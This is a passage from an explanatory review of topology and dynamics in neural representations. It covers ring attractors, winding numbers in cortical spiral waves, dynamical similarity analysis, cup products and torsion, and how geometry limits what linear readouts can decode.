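|---|---|---|
| −15 | 4.00 and 3.88 | 1.00 and 0.26 |
| 0 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.00 and 0.26 | 4.00 and 3.88 |

All three networks compute the same function. With λ = −15, the hidden activity is almost a circle, and the second layer accounts for nearly all the difference between the inputs. If the second layer starts at zero, the hidden ring already has a radius of 3.87 before training, so learning hardly changes it. With λ = 0 and small initial weights, the hidden ellipse takes on the proportions of the task during training. With λ = 15, most of the difference between the inputs arises in the hidden layer.

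Dominé and colleagues derive exact formulas for how the hidden representation changes during training, including the similarities between its responses to different inputs. They find that whether training is lazy or rich depends on how λ, the balance between layers, interacts with the overall size of the weights and the architecture. Their solutions require uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a hidden layer as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Nonlinear networks have fewer conservation laws, so the balance constrains them less.

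The three ellipses have the same Betti numbers, so counting holes would not reveal the effect of λ on the trained representation. During training, however, the sign of λ can affect the topology. If λ is negative, W₁W₁ᵀ equals W₂ᵀW₂ plus |λ|I, so the first layer can never flatten any hidden direction. With λ = −15, every half-axis of the hidden ellipse stays at 3.87 or more, and the ring remains a ring throughout training. If λ is positive, the first layer can temporarily map the ring to a line segment before the ring opens again.

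## What is conserved while neural activity unfolds?

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed and only its activity changes. A frictionless pendulum conserves energy as it swings, but brains and most recurrent networks are more like a pendulum that is slowed by friction and repeatedly pushed. They are dissipative, meaning activity from different starting states tends to converge, and driven, meaning inputs keep changing the activity.

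### Why constants like energy are rare

Suppose a neuron's firing rate x follows dx/dt = −x + 5, so it settles at 5 from any starting rate. A continuous quantity C(x) that stayed constant as x changed would have to equal C(5) at every starting rate, so it couldn't distinguish one state from another. The same argument holds for any number of neurons if all activity settles to a single fixed point, a state in which activity no longer changes. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes such networks as having fading memory.

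Conserved quantities do exist if they are allowed to be discontinuous. If two rates x and y both decay to zero with the same time constant, the ratio y/x never changes. But the ratio is undefined at (0, 0), and near that point even slight noise can change it greatly.

A network with two stable fixed points retains one fact about its past, namely which fixed point it is heading for. Without noise or new input, this label never changes. It has only two values, though, and jumps from one to the other at the border between the starting states that lead to each fixed point.

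### A remembered value

A continuous attractor escapes the argument because activity settles onto an unbroken set of fixed points. A two-neuron example comes from Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*. Each neuron inhibits the other:

dx/dt = −x + max(0, 1 − y) and dy/dt = −y + max(0, 1 − x).

While both rates are below 1, both right-hand sides equal 1 − x − y, so the difference x − y stays constant and the sum x + y approaches 1. Starting rates of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.3) both lead to (0.6, 0.4), because they have the same difference, 0.2, and the final rates don't depend on the initial sum.

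A ring attractor, such as the one that may maintain the head-direction ring, stores a value as the position of its activity bump. Without input, this position stays constant, and it differs between states, as the pendulum's energy does.

Noise gradually destroys this memory. If a disturbance moves the activity off the ring, the activity returns, but nothing reverses movement along the ring. Independent disturbances add up as a random walk, so the typical error grows with the square root of time. A bump that typically drifts by 2 degrees in one second will drift by about 6 degrees in 9 seconds and 20 degrees in 100.

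### When the connections are slightly wrong

Small errors in the connections cause a different problem, because they make the difference x − y shrink or grow on its own. If the two neurons inhibit each other with strength w instead of 1, this difference changes at the rate (w − 1)(x − y). With w = 0.99, it halves about every 69 time units, and activity eventually settles at a single fixed point where both neurons fire at the same rate. With w = 1.01, it doubles about every 69 time units until one neuron falls silent, which leaves only two stable states. For neurons with a response time of 10 milliseconds, 69 time units is about 0.7 seconds.

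Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it is serious because real synapses constantly fluctuate in strength. Ring attractors have it too. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the connections in a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's heading system, the ring of fixed points collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated ones. The number depended on which connections changed and in which direction, but it stayed the same over a range of change sizes. Some other ring attractor models have only isolated fixed points even without such changes, because they form a true continuum only with infinitely many neurons.

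They respond to the fine-tuning problem by arguing that the ring itself survives. They use a theorem by Neil Fenichel, which applies if activity returns to the ring quickly from every side. A small enough change in the dynamics then leaves a closed loop near the original ring. The loop still attracts activity, and activity that starts on it stays on it, but now moves slowly along it, either towards one of several stable fixed points or around the loop without stopping.

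For example, let the bump's position θ change at a rate of

a − 0.5 sin(6θ) degrees per second.

If a is 0, there are six stable positions, 60 degrees apart, with an unstable position halfway between each neighbouring pair. The bump moves at most 0.5 degrees per second, so the error is at most 5 degrees after 10 seconds, although it can eventually reach 30. If a is 1, there are no fixed points and the bump circulates indefinitely. Ságodi and colleagues prove that, in general, the average error is at most the elapsed time multiplied by the highest speed on the loop. Drift that takes 1,000 seconds has little effect on working memory, which usually needs to last tens of seconds at most.

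The shape an experimenter finds would depend on when they record. Soon after a variety of inputs, the activity vectors of the network with a = 0 would form a ring, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). Several minutes later, without noise or further input, nearly all of them would lie in six clusters, with Betti numbers (6, 0, 0).

To see whether training produces such loops, the researchers trained recurrent networks of several designs, with 64 to 256 neurons, either to track a heading from turning speed or to remember a target's position on a circle. The successful networks had a slow, attracting set with the topology of the remembered variable, usually a ring with separate fixed points on it. On the heading task, the error stayed within the predicted limit at 256 steps, when the training trials ended. Much later, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points,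 so networks that did equally well over 256 steps could differ greatly later.

This is a good defence of the ring attractor as an approximation. However, the researchers described the topology in detail for only a representative set of networks, and they added noise during training, which favours solutions that attract nearby activity. The theorem also covers only sufficiently small changes, and it doesn't establish whether the fluctuations of real synapses are small enough.

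### Winding numbers

Some quantities cannot change gradually because they take only whole-number values. One is the winding number, which can be measured in oscillating activity spread over a surface such as the cortex. Each point on the surface has a phase, its current position in the cycle from 0 to 360 degrees. The winding number is the total change in phase around a closed path on the surface, counted in full turns. This total must be a whole number because the path ends at the phase where it began.

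Suppose four electrodes around a square record phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each step around the square, including the last one back to the start, adds 90 degrees, so the total is 360 and the winding number is 1. If the first phase shifts to 20 degrees, the steps become 70, 90, 90 and 110, which still add up to 360. Phases of 0, 60, 90 and 30 give steps of 60, 30, −60 and −30, which add up to 0, so the winding number is 0.

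The winding number is always a whole number, so it can't change gradually. It stays the same as long as every place on the path has a definite phase that changes smoothly. The phase is undefined only where the oscillation has no amplitude, which happens at the centre of a vortex, the point around which a spiral wave turns. The winding number can therefore change only when a vortex crosses the path.

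For example, let the phase at each place be its compass direction from the vortex. If the vortex is at the centre of a circular path of radius 1, the phase turns through 360 degrees along the path. If the vortex moves to a point 2 units from the centre, the phase only swings 30 degrees to either side and back, so the winding number is 0. The winding number changes at the moment the vortex crosses the path. Two vortices that turn in opposite directions cancel, so they can meet and disappear inside a path without changing its winding number.

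Friction doesn't affect this argument, so dissipative systems can have winding numbers too. A winding number describes the pattern at a single moment, which a Betti number of the activity vectors does not. If every electrode records a regular oscillation at the same frequency, the activity vectors will normally trace a ring over time, whether the wave on the cortex is a clockwise spiral, an anticlockwise spiral or a straight front. The sign of the winding number distinguishes the two spirals.

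Recordings sample the phase only at discrete points and with noise. *Role of chloride concentration in modulating seizure transitions* (2026) locates the centres of spirals in simulated seizures by finding small closed paths with a winding number of 1 or −1. *Spike-to-Field Mechanisms of Turbulence-Like Dynamics in Spatial Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar test to the smallest squares of a grid, but counts a vortex only if the amplitude around it exceeds the 60th percentile, because weak oscillations give unreliable phases.

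### Spiral waves in the human cortex

In 2023, Yiben Xu, Pulin Gong and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that spiral waves are common in fMRI recordings of the human cortex, both at rest and during tasks. Deco, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026) describe the detection method in *The turbulent brain*. Researchers flatten the cortex into a two-dimensional map, compute the phase of the signal at each point, and measure the curl of the phase flow, which is high where the phase rotates around a centre. The sign of the curl gives the direction of rotation.

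The University of Sydney's *Scientists discover spiral-shaped signals that organise brain activity* (2023) summarises the main findings from brain scans of 100 young adults. The spirals often appeared at the boundaries between functional networks, and their direction of rotation changed with the task. According to Deco and colleagues, the spirals' properties can be used to classify tasks. A spiral can rotate in only two directions, so distinguishing several tasks must also depend on where the spirals occur. Location then provides much of the information, as it does for the local measures of brain connectivity that distinguished tasks in other fMRI recordings.

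A nonzero winding number alone is weak evidence of an organized wave, as a later study from the same group shows. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of sleep spindles form spiral waves*, Xu, McInnes and colleagues (2025) used dense arrays of scalp electrodes to record nine patients with sleep apnoea. They looked for spirals in sleep spindles, which are short bursts of oscillation at 11 to 15 cycles per second. For comparison, they randomized the phases while preserving how similar the signals were at nearby places and times. Spirals appeared in the randomized data too, but they were much smaller. The researchers therefore kept only spirals that completed three rotations and were at least as large as the 95th percentile of the random ones. These were present for about 41% of the duration of the spindles.

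Other researchers question whether apparent waves really travel. *Sequentially activated discrete modules appear as traveling waves in neuronal measurements* explains that separate groups of neurons activating one after another can look like a wave if the measurements are too coarse. Even one stationary source can look like a wave, because as it gets stronger, its signal crosses the detection threshold later at places farther away. A related worry is that scalp recordings blur small local sources into large waves. *The dominance of large-scale phase dynamics in human cortex* measures phase inside the grey matter and finds that large-scale patterns still dominate there. This makes blurring a less likely explanation for large waves in general, but it doesn't test the fMRI spirals. The fMRI signal lags behind neural activity by different amounts in different regions, which could also look like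 differences in phase. ScienceAlert notes that the 2023 recordings captured only slow waves.

Deco and colleagues point out that it is also hard to model how spirals interact, so they replace the curl with a measure of how closely neighbouring places are synchronized. Across 100 people, the overall levels of turbulence from the two measures had a correlation of 0.57, so they share about a third of their variance. The team's models distinguish tasks from rest, and parts of a task from each other. But synchrony has no direction of rotation, so the new measure discards the sign of the winding number, which changed with the task in the 2023 study.

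### Dynamics as a rule for classification

One can also classify systems by their entire dynamics rather than by a quantity that stays constant. Two systems are topologically conjugate if a relabelling of their states turns each step of one into a step of the other. *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) points out that conjugacy is an equivalence relation, so it sorts networks into classes that don't overlap. The paper speculates that the clusters it found among trained networks are such classes.

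The number of fixed points and the number of stable fixed points are invariants of conjugacy. If h conjugates f to g and f(x) = x, then g(h(x)) = h(f(x)) = h(x), so h takes every fixed point of f to a fixed point of g, and its inverse takes every fixed point of g to one of f.

Conjugacy can be too strict or too loose a test of whether two networks perform the same computation. It separates a perfect ring attractor from one that drifts very slowly toward six stable positions, even though a ten-second memory test could not distinguish them. It can also group together memories that decay at different rates. Suppose one memory halves at every step, x → x/2, and another falls to a third, x → x/3. For positive x, the relabelling h(x) = x^1.585 takes 2 to 3 and 4 to 9, turning each halving into a division by three. Extended to zero and the negative numbers, it makes the two systems conjugate, although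 one decays faster. Requiring both h and its inverse to be smooth rules this out, because smooth relabellings preserve the rate of decay at a fixed point.

### Different geometry, similar fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks that differed in architecture and activation function. Each network learned one of three tasks, including producing a sine wave and adding up evidence over time. The geometry of the networks' activity varied considerably with their design, but the arrangement of their fixed points varied far less. This suggested that a task largely determines the dynamics but not the geometry.

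Their comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, which most of their networks had. Ságodi and colleagues found that this number varied much more in networks that remember an angle. Remembering an angle for 256 steps requires a slow ring, but it doesn't require a particular number of fixed points on the ring. That can't fully explain the difference, because adding up evidence also requires a continuous memory. The method of finding fixed points may also matter. Ságodi's group looked for places on the ring where the flow reverses direction, which can reveal weak fixed points that make little difference to the task.

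### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023 to compare dynamics without having to match fixed points. It relies on the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule for functions of its state. For example, the system

x → x/2, y → y/3 + x²

is nonlinear. If we also track z = x², the rule becomes x → x/2, y → y/3 + z and z → z/4, which is linear. Most systems would need infinitely many such functions, so in practice researchers fit a finite matrix, usually to measurements at a series of delays. DSA takes the matrices F and G of two systems and finds the smallest difference between G and QFQ⁻¹, where Q can be any rotation or reflection.

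Godara and colleagues object that most relabellings of states don't act on these matrices as rotations. A small example shows the difficulty. Let x shrink to 0.9x and y to 0.5y at each step. In the new coordinates u = x + y and v = y, the same system is

u → 0.9u − 0.4v, v → 0.5v.

A rotation leaves the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged, but this sum is 1.06 in the old coordinates and 1.22 in the new ones. Therefore no rotation can align the two matrices, and DSA would give a positive distance between a system and itself.

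DSA can also fail to separate systems that differ. Suppose one system shifts endless sequences of 0s and 1s one place to the left at each step, and another does the same with sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. In the first system, 4 sequences return to their starting position after two steps. In the second, 9 do, so the systems aren't conjugate. Yet when all symbols are equally likely, their exact Koopman operators match under an infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation.

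Godara and colleagues also tested DSA and their own method on delayed measurements, the setting DSA was designed for. They compared a system that contracts towards a fixed point with relabelled copies of itself. As the relabelling became stronger, DSA's distance, scaled for the size of the matrix, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the dynamics were the same. Their own method, which again had the right relabelling among its candidates, never gave a distance above about 0.08.

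*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* reduces computing time enough to compare many models, training conditions and recordings. It also aims to estimate conjugacy, but nobody knows which candidate relabellings to allow when aligning real recordings, and greater speed alone doesn't resolve this. Godara and colleagues suggest using invertible neural networks to provide a flexible family of relabellings, but with short, noisy recordings, a very flexible family might also align systems that are not conjugate.

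## What can differ between systems with the same topology?

Systems with equal invariants often don't belong in the same class, which limits the use of invariants for classifying representations. Betti numbers miss some differences between shapes, and systems with exactly the same shape can still work differently. In the grid-cell model of Benas and colleagues, for example, three different patterns of connections all produced the same torus.

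### A torus or a sphere with two loops

A torus and a sphere with two loops attached both have Betti numbers (1, 2, 1), but their cup products differ. The cup product multiplies cocycles, which here assign numbers to edges and can also be used to give each point an angle around a loop.

Gluing each side of a square to the opposite side makes a torus. The horizontal sides become a loop a, the vertical sides become a loop b, and all four corners become a single point. A diagonal c from the lower left to the upper right cuts the square into two triangles. Following a and then b, along two sides of one triangle, leads from the start of c to its end, and so does following b and then a, along two sides of the other.

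The cocycle α counts horizontal turns, so it is 1 on a, 0 on b and 1 on c. The cocycle β counts vertical turns, so it is 0 on a, 1 on b and 1 on c. For each triangle, the cup product multiplies α's value on the first side of the path by β's value on the second. This gives 1 × 1 = 1 for the path a, b and 0 × 0 = 0 for the path b, a. The triangles have opposite orientations, so the total over the torus is 1 − 0 = 1, whereas a trivial product would total 0.

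On the sphere with two loops, all such products are zero because the attached loops are not part of any two-dimensional piece, as *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) explains. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) measures the interaction between the loops numerically and reports 0.54 for a torus and 0.002 for a sphere with two loops.

*Persistent Cup-Length* (2021) tracks these products across scales, as a barcode does for holes. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* applied the method to grid cells and also tested it on 2,000 points from a torus with a tube of radius 2. The method found the torus in every trial when the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less. At 0.3, it failed in every trial with 150 landmarks but succeeded in 80% of trials with 250.

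Adding the cup product still doesn't give a complete invariant. For example, a cylinder and a circle also have the same cup products.

### Counting modulo 2 and modulo 3

The same square gives a Klein bottle if one pair of sides is glued in reverse. The sides of the square then add up differently:

torus: a + b − a − b = 0

Klein bottle: a + b − a + b = 2b.

The torus and the Klein bottle can each be built from one point, two loops and one face, so β₁ = 2 − rank ∂₂ and β₂ = 1 − rank ∂₂. The rank is always 0 for the torus, but for the Klein bottle it depends on the modulus. Modulo 2, the face's boundary, 2b, equals 0, so the rank is 0 and the Betti numbers are (1, 2, 1), the same as for a torus. Modulo 3, 2b is not 0, so the rank is 1 and the Betti numbers are (1, 1, 0), the same as for a circle.

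The difference arises because going around b twice bounds the surface, but going around it once does not. Mathematicians call this torsion. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* shows the effect in barcodes from 500 convolutional filters sampled from a model of the Klein bottle. The cavity bar and one of the two long loop bars disappear when the arithmetic changes from modulo 2 to modulo 3.

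Obayashi and Yoshiwaki (2019), in *Field choice problem in persistent homology*, found torsion in one of 10,000 random point clouds in three dimensions. In a separate test with Vietoris–Rips complexes, torsion occurred in none of 1,000 clouds in three dimensions but in 58 of 1,000 in 40 dimensions. The choice of coefficient field may therefore matter more for recordings of many neurons than for three-dimensional shapes.

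Torsion is also easy to destroy. Walch (2025), in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, removed it from a cloud of 600 points by adding noise to 10 of them. In another cloud, torsion disappeared when Walch shrank one axis to a twentieth of its length and tripled another, although this rescaling is a homeomorphism. A noisy recording that gives the same barcode modulo 2 and modulo 3 is therefore only weak evidence against a Klein bottle.

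### Why no list of invariants is enough

Markov's theorem implies that no computable invariant can classify all four-dimensional manifolds. Friedl, Hirsch and Kegel (2026) prove the theorem in *The Unsolvability of the Homeomorphism Problem* using a problem about strings of symbols.

Suppose we have some symbols and a list of strings that we may insert or erase anywhere. With the symbol a and the strings aa and aaa, we can erase everything. To remove a single a, we insert aa next to it and then erase aaa. If the list contains only aa, a single a can never disappear. No algorithm can decide, for every such list, whether it allows us to erase everything. (The full problem also gives each symbol an inverse that cancels it.)

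For any list, one can construct a four-dimensional manifold in which symbols correspond to loops, and a string can be erased exactly when its loop can shrink to a point. This manifold is homeomorphic to a certain standard one exactly when every string can be erased. An algorithm that could decide whether any two four-dimensional manifolds are homeomorphic could therefore decide whether every string can be erased, which is impossible.

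The theorem matters little for the shapes found so far in brains and networks, which are mostly curves and surfaces. According to Friedl and colleagues, the problem is solved for closed orientable manifolds of up to three dimensions, which include the three-dimensional torus found in grid cells with head-direction tuning. Two grid-cell modules together should give a four-dimensional torus, but the theorem only rules out a method that works for every pair of manifolds, so particular pairs may still be distinguishable. Algorithms for comparing manifolds also need an exact description of each one, and for neural data the harder problem is getting that description from noisy points.

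### Shapes without holes

A line segment, a piece of a helix and a disc all have Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), because each can shrink to a point within itself.

The disc does differ topologically from the other two. Removing a point from the middle of a segment leaves two pieces, while removing one from the middle of a disc leaves one piece with a hole. Betti numbers of the whole shape don't reveal this difference, but testing the neighbourhood around each point can.

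The segment, the helix and the open curves found in language models are all homeomorphic, so no topological invariant can distinguish them. If any smooth change of coordinates is allowed, as in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, they should count as the same. But topological invariants don't capture the bend, which mattered in the steering experiments.

A barcode also can't show what a ring stands for or the order of the items around it. Suppose a model placed the weekdays evenly around a circle in the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. The seven points would be in the same places as in the usual order, so the barcode would be identical. But moving from one day to the next calendar day would be a turn of about 103 degrees instead of 51.

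### What a weighted sum can read

A more basic objection is that topology doesn't determine which classes of activity a neuron can separate. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold, so it can separate two classes of activity vectors only if a flat boundary, such as a line or a plane, runs between them. Stretching and bending can create or remove such a boundary without changing the topology.

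Suppose two neurons respond to four stimuli with the activity vectors

(0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

The next neuron should respond to the last two stimuli but not to the first two. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and no choice of weights solves it. The vectors in each pair add up to (1, 1), so for any weights, both pairs have the same total weighted sum. But to respond correctly, the neuron would need a total above twice its threshold for the last pair and at most twice its threshold for the first.

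Now add a third neuron, whose activity is z = max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are the activities of the first two. The vectors become

(0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

The weighted sum x + y − 2z is 0 for the first two stimuli and 1 for the last two, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Both arrangements are four separate points, so they are homeomorphic. They are also homeomorphic if x and y can take any value from 0 to 1. The vectors then form a square sheet, which the third neuron folds along a diagonal without tearing it or gluing any points together, so the Betti numbers are (1, 0, 0) before and after the fold.

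Two systems can have exactly the same geometry but differ in which stimulus each point represents. If the stimuli at (1, 1) and (1, 0) in the original arrangement swap places, the second neuron alone can now separate the classes, although the four points and their barcode are unchanged.

*From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in the visual area V2 of two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether an illusory edge between moving dots tilted left or right, which depended on a combination of three features of the motion. Along the directions that encoded these features, the responses to the eight stimuli lay near the corners of a cube, with left and right tilts intermixed so that no plane could separate them. About 30 milliseconds later, the activity of the 93 recorded neurons also began to vary along another direction, which separated the tilts.

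Learning can also change what linear decoders can recover from neural activity. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned that an XOR combination of colour and shape predicted a reward. Early in training, colour, shape and the combination could all be decoded linearly. Later, decoding was less accurate for colour and shape but about as accurate for the combination. If this process went to completion, the four conditions would merge into two points and β₀ would fall from 4 to 2. Decoding can get worse gradually as the points approach each other, but β₀ changes only when they merge.

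Making more distinctions readable can leave a decoder less able to classify stimuli it wasn't trained on. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that when four stimuli form a square, a decoder that learns to recognize shape from red stimuli also works for blue ones. The fold weakens this kind of generalization. In the three-neuron arrangement, suppose a decoder learns to read x only from stimuli with y = 1. The boundary halfway between the two training vectors is x + z = 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) lies on this boundary, so the decoder can't classify it. A decoder trained the same way on the flat arrangement would classify the corresponding stimulus correctly.

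How much information a weighted sum can extract also depends on how widely the responses to each object spread. According to *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, a large layer of N neurons can usually separate at most about 2N objects with randomly assigned labels. It reaches this limit only if each object always produces the same vector. If the responses to each object fill a ball, larger balls lower the limit, although balls of all sizes are homeomorphic.

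The objection is strongest for the next layer of neurons. Later layers can fold the activity again, as the third neuron did, so a distinction that can't be read from one weighted sum may still become readable. But no later layer can separate two stimuli whose vectors have become identical. Topology therefore bears on what a system could still recover without noise, and geometry determines what it can read immediately. Beshkov leaves open which kind of change matters more for a network's performance.

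### Adding dimension, curvature and distance

Even if these objections are right, topology can still serve as a coarse first division, since no amount of bending turns a ring into an open curve. Within each class, one can compare dimension, curvature and distances, or use a measure that combines topology with geometry, as Lin and Kriegeskorte do. Each addition distinguishes more shapes but makes the classification less robust in some way.

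Dimension, under its most general definition, is itself a topological invariant (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). Adding it to the classification distinguishes a curve from a disc and still allows the same changes of coordinates. However, it makes the classification more sensitive to noise. If a curve in three-dimensional space acquires any thickness, it becomes a three-dimensional solid, while its Betti numbers stay the same.

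Many estimators of dimension treat a small neighbourhood of each point as flat, so the result depends on the size of that neighbourhood. Suppose noise moves points on a circle of radius 1 by about 0.05. Within a distance of 0.05, the points look like a filled patch. Within a distance of 1, the circle bends about 0.5 away from its tangent, which can also look like a second dimension. A distance of about 0.3 is a reasonable compromise, because the circle then bends by only about 0.045. With more noise or a sharper bend, no distance may be suitable.

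Curvature distinguishes a straight line from a helix, but it isn't preserved by homeomorphisms or by linear maps that stretch some directions more than others. Estimates of it are also very sensitive to noise. If three points lie in a row, 0.1 apart, and noise moves the middle one sideways by 0.01, the circle through them has a radius of about 0.5, so the straight line appears to have a curvature of about 2. If the points were half as far apart, the same error would give a curvature about four times as large. Sampling more closely can therefore make a simple estimate worse.

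Better estimators can reduce the problem. In *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025), simple curvature estimates for points near spheres became more biased as the noise or the dimension increased. A corrected method gave estimates close to the true value for spheres of radius 2 with noise of up to 0.05. Estimates for real representations are harder to check because nobody knows the true curvature.

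Distances between all pairs of activity vectors contain the most information, because they determine the whole arrangement up to rotation, reflection and a shift of the origin. A little noise changes them only slightly, but they also change under linear stretches that the next layer can undo. Comparing distances therefore gives weight to some differences that don't affect what the network computes.

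Some common measures aren't even invariant under rotation. One is a version of parallel analysis, which estimates how many principal components are meaningful. It shuffles each neuron's activity separately and counts the leading components that have more variance in the real data than in the shuffled data. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 4 and 1. The principal components have the same variances, and shuffling hardly changes them, so none count as meaningful. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, each new coordinate has a variance of 2.5. The largest component still has a variance of 4 in the real data but only about 2.5 after shuffling, so one component now counts as meaningful.

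Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested this in language models by rotating their internal coordinates and adjusting the weights so that the models computed the same function. In one test, the variances of the principal components stayed exactly the same, but the number of components the method selected changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Karasan also used the models' activity to judge whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Scores that are invariant under rotation were about as accurate as the score based on parallel analysis.
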